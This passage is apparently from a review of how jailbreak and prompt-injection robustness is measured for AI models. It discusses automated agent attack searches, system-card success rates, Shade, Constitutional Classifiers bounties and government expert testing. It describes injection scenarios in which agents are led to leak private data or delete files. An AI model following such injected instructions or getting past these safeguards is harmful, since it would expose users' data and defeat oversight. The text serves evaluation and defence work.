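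Gautam and colleagues tested how much that freedom matters by running the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds under three sets of rules. Over the later rounds, attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. Building two sets of 200 prompts this way cost $116 and took about 15 hours. On models not used in the search, prompts from one of the sets succeeded 17.0 percentage points more often than those from the strongest existing collection.

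Mao and colleagues' system also works without access to the target model's internals. With one attempt per new case, it succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods, their adaptation of AUTORISE. The fixed attacks that came with the three benchmarks averaged 37.0%, better than any of the five, and on one benchmark they slightly outperformed Mao and colleagues' system. Fixed attacks are therefore still worth running alongside an automated search.

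### Agent search as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of search, and that a defence which fails has no credible claim to robustness. The second point is hard to dispute if the claim covers white-box attackers. An attack that stays within the stated threat model, and that a tester confirms works, counts against the claim whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

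The cost is also modest for a team that can train a defence. The agents in *Claudini* ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five data-centre GPUs. GPT-5.5 averaged 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. The attacks in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees. Designers who know little about attacks could no longer use that as a reason to test against old ones.

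The result of an agent search, though, depends on the agent, its instructions, its library and when someone stops it, which is the kind of variation AutoAttack was built to avoid. Companies also keep replacing the models that agents run on. A defence tested with GLM-5.1 could look much better than one tested with Kimi K2.6 only because the models differed. Agent search can therefore serve as the minimum testing behind a robustness claim, but not as a way to rank defences.

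The search also works best when each attempt returns a detailed score, which is partly why Panfilov and colleagues chose white-box attacks. A defence that reveals only whether an attack succeeded could survive the search without being any stronger than one that reveals more.

An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence of robustness if the agent usually breaks weak defences. Suppose 80 of 100 new defences are weak, and an agent breaks 37% of those and none of the others. About 70 defences survive, and 50 of them are weak, so surviving the test lowers the chance that a defence is weak only from 80% to 72%. If the agent breaks 87% of weak defences instead, about 30 survive and 10 of them are weak, so the chance falls to roughly a third. In AutoAdvExBench, the combined agents scored 37% on real code and 87% on teaching code, so a tester who measured an agent on teaching code could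 greatly overestimate how strongly its failures indicate that a real defence is robust.

*APEX* (2026), which introduces a defence for agents that use tools, tried AutoDojo, an automated attack that needs only outputs. In its own tests, *AutoDojo* (2026) had matched or beaten four earlier adaptive attacks on every defence but one. Without a defence, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of the four. When *APEX* used it to attack DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, it did little better than the benchmark's original attacks. *APEX* sensibly left this result out of its main adaptive tests because AutoDojo put so little extra pressure on the defence, and called for stronger attacks.

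Designers can make a failed search more informative by showing that the same agent, with the same budget, breaks the model once they remove the defence. They can also plant a weakness in the defence, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers, and check that the agent finds it. Publishing the agent's logs would let readers see whether the agent ran a correctly implemented attack that failed or spent its time dealing with an old software library.

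## Judging the robustness claims made for deployed models

Developers usually publish robustness results in a *system card*, which describes how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, show what to look for. (Anthropic announced an upgrade in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) For Fable 5.1 alone, Anthropic reports prompt-injection success rates from 0% to 56.87%, depending on the attacker, the task and the safeguards in use.

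### One model, many success rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks on Fable 5.1. None of the attacks had been adjusted to that model. In each of the benchmark's 37 scenarios, an attacker uses an injection to try to make an agent do serious damage, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15.

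Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. It therefore also reports results for Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each scenario:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
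| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The probes inspect what the agent reads and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. They stopped most of the stronger attacker's attempts but protected only two more scenarios, so they would do little against someone who can keep trying.

The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier Shade, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, far more than on Fable 5.1.

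Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well. But Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

The results also cover more than one model. When a filter for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack occurred on a request it answered, so the misuse filter had increased exposure to a different danger. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those were only the requests the filter had not flagged, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of the others.

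### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters that surround it in normal use, so the results probably understate how well the full product resists. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this accounts for part of Astra's lead over those models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

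A better test used attackers that read the model's answers and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and it counted Astra as successful only if the model withstood every attempt allowed. Astra did better than earlier models.

OpenAI's main internal attacker for prompt injection is GPT-Red, an automated system that it also uses to train its models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Some of that gain may be specific to GPT-Red, because GPT-Red was used in training. At a failure rate of 0.21% per try, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

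Gray Swan also tested Astra, using a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. Attacks on Astra had an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 1.0% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1. This comparison is fairer than most because the same outside company ran both tests, but the safeguards differed. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic turned off its specific protections against prompt injection but left its misuse filters on.

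### Who decides that an attack worked

Anthropic also hired outside companies to try to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had not produced a complete working exploit on its own in any of them. In four sessions the testers did get a complete working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied crucial parts.

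Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. A tester could check this prediction by giving a weaker model the same tasks alone. Anthropic, whose model is under test, also wrote the policy that defines a break and made the final judgement.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar public dispute. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

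*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, rather than leaving the decision to the developer. The judges confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies caused most of these, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

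In Anthropic's automated cyber test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, but the test covers only one of the many kinds of harm in the outside study. Anthropic also tested the models without extra safeguards on a broader set of plain harmful requests, and the share of harmless answers fell slightly, from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1.

### Bounties and public competitions

Paying outsiders to attack a system brings in ideas its designers would not have had. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one filter checks the user's input and another checks the model's answer as it appears. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found no *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single approach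 that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic ran a public demonstration of it for a week in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The early version's 3,000 hours without being broken were therefore weak evidence about how robust a usable version would be.

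*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a later system that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A filter that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to one that uses more. The system refuses 0.05% of requests in real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a strict criterion for a successful attack, since one that worked on seven of the eight questions would not count.

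Public competitions have tested AI agents on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one in which participants competed for cash prizes by trying to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Only about 3% of their 1.8 million attacks succeeded (more than 60,000), but when the organisers turned the results into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries.

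The Gray Swan benchmark in both system cards grew out of later competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from government institutes in the United States and Britain, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the companies it scores. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. This makes the set useful for testing new models, but it leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model.

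### Expert effort and government testing

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. This is a large improvement, but a skilled attacker would still need only about a working day.

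Expert time is a useful measure because it doesn't require a fixed set of attacks, but it varies with the experts' skill and what they already know. The institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute gets access that other outsiders lack. In earlier joint work, OpenAI set up special configurations for the institute's testers, who submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems in its software and retrained its filters to deal with others.

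A fix for a jailbreak needs its own adaptive test. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. That figure does not measure how well the filter blocks other techniques.

### Continuous testing of Gemini

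Google DeepMind made adaptive testing part of development instead of a final check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes automated attacks that the company continuously runs against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. In the test scenario, an agent reads material containing an injection meant to make it send the user's private information to an attacker.

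The repeated tests changed how Google DeepMind chose defences for Gemini. Several had looked effective against fixed attacks but were much less effective against attacks adapted to them. The company also found that a more capable model was not necessarily harder to attack. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections, which made the model more resistant without a noticeable loss of general ability, though some adaptive attacks still worked. The company used its own attacks for both the training examples and much of the testing, so an outside attacker is a useful check here too.

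The industry as a whole has made similar progress. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection success rates had declined over time. It also describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that a single failure does less damage.

### What deployment adds and what it hides

Academic researchers usually attack a model they have downloaded, or a defence running on their own computers. Developers can test the system that people use, including its filters and monitoring, and can measure refusals on real traffic. They can also suspend accounts, which may stop an attacker long before the 200th attempt.

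Suspending accounts helps much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, on average one of those thousand agents would follow the injected instructions.

Monitoring can also distort outside tests. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so a researcher who has sent hundreds of attacks may be testing a stricter system than ordinary users get. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards hidden from users, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic as later calling this the wrong trade-off. Anthropic also changed its *System Card* (2026) for that model two days after publication, including the description of one group of safeguards.

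Scores from different dates are hard to compare, even for one model. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Gray Swan had found that some earlier Shade runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Outsiders can't easily detect such problems, because they have neither the private attackers nor a fixed copy of the model.

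### Questions to ask about a success rate

The Decoder's July article also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded 0% of the time across 129 scenarios, and that Anthropic considered the model nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software. Anthropic's September card contains a similar result for Fable 5.1, with no successful attacks in 110 browser scenarios. Seven questions help to interpret it:

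| Question | Answer for the 0% result |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the testers attack? | Fable 5.1 in the product Claude Cowork, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without them, attacks broke 10 of the 110 scenarios. |
| Did the attacker adapt to this system? | No. Testers developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them. |
| How many attempts did the attacker get? | Ten per scenario, or 1,100 in total. |
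| Who judged success? | A program in each test environment checked whether the injection had worked. |
| Did outsiders run the test? | No. Anthropic ran it on its own scenarios. |
| How much legitimate work do the safeguards block? | The success rate doesn't show this. |
| Can anyone repeat it? | Not without Anthropic's scenarios and the same version of the product. |

The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks developed for an older model, though zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% for such attacks, if the scenarios are a fair sample. The result is weak evidence that the browser agent is nearly immune, because nobody in this test tried to get around the safeguards. In the coding tests, a better-trained attacker raised the attack success rate on the same model from 9% to 57%. Training an attacker against the browser agent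 with its safeguards on would test the claim of near-immunity much better.
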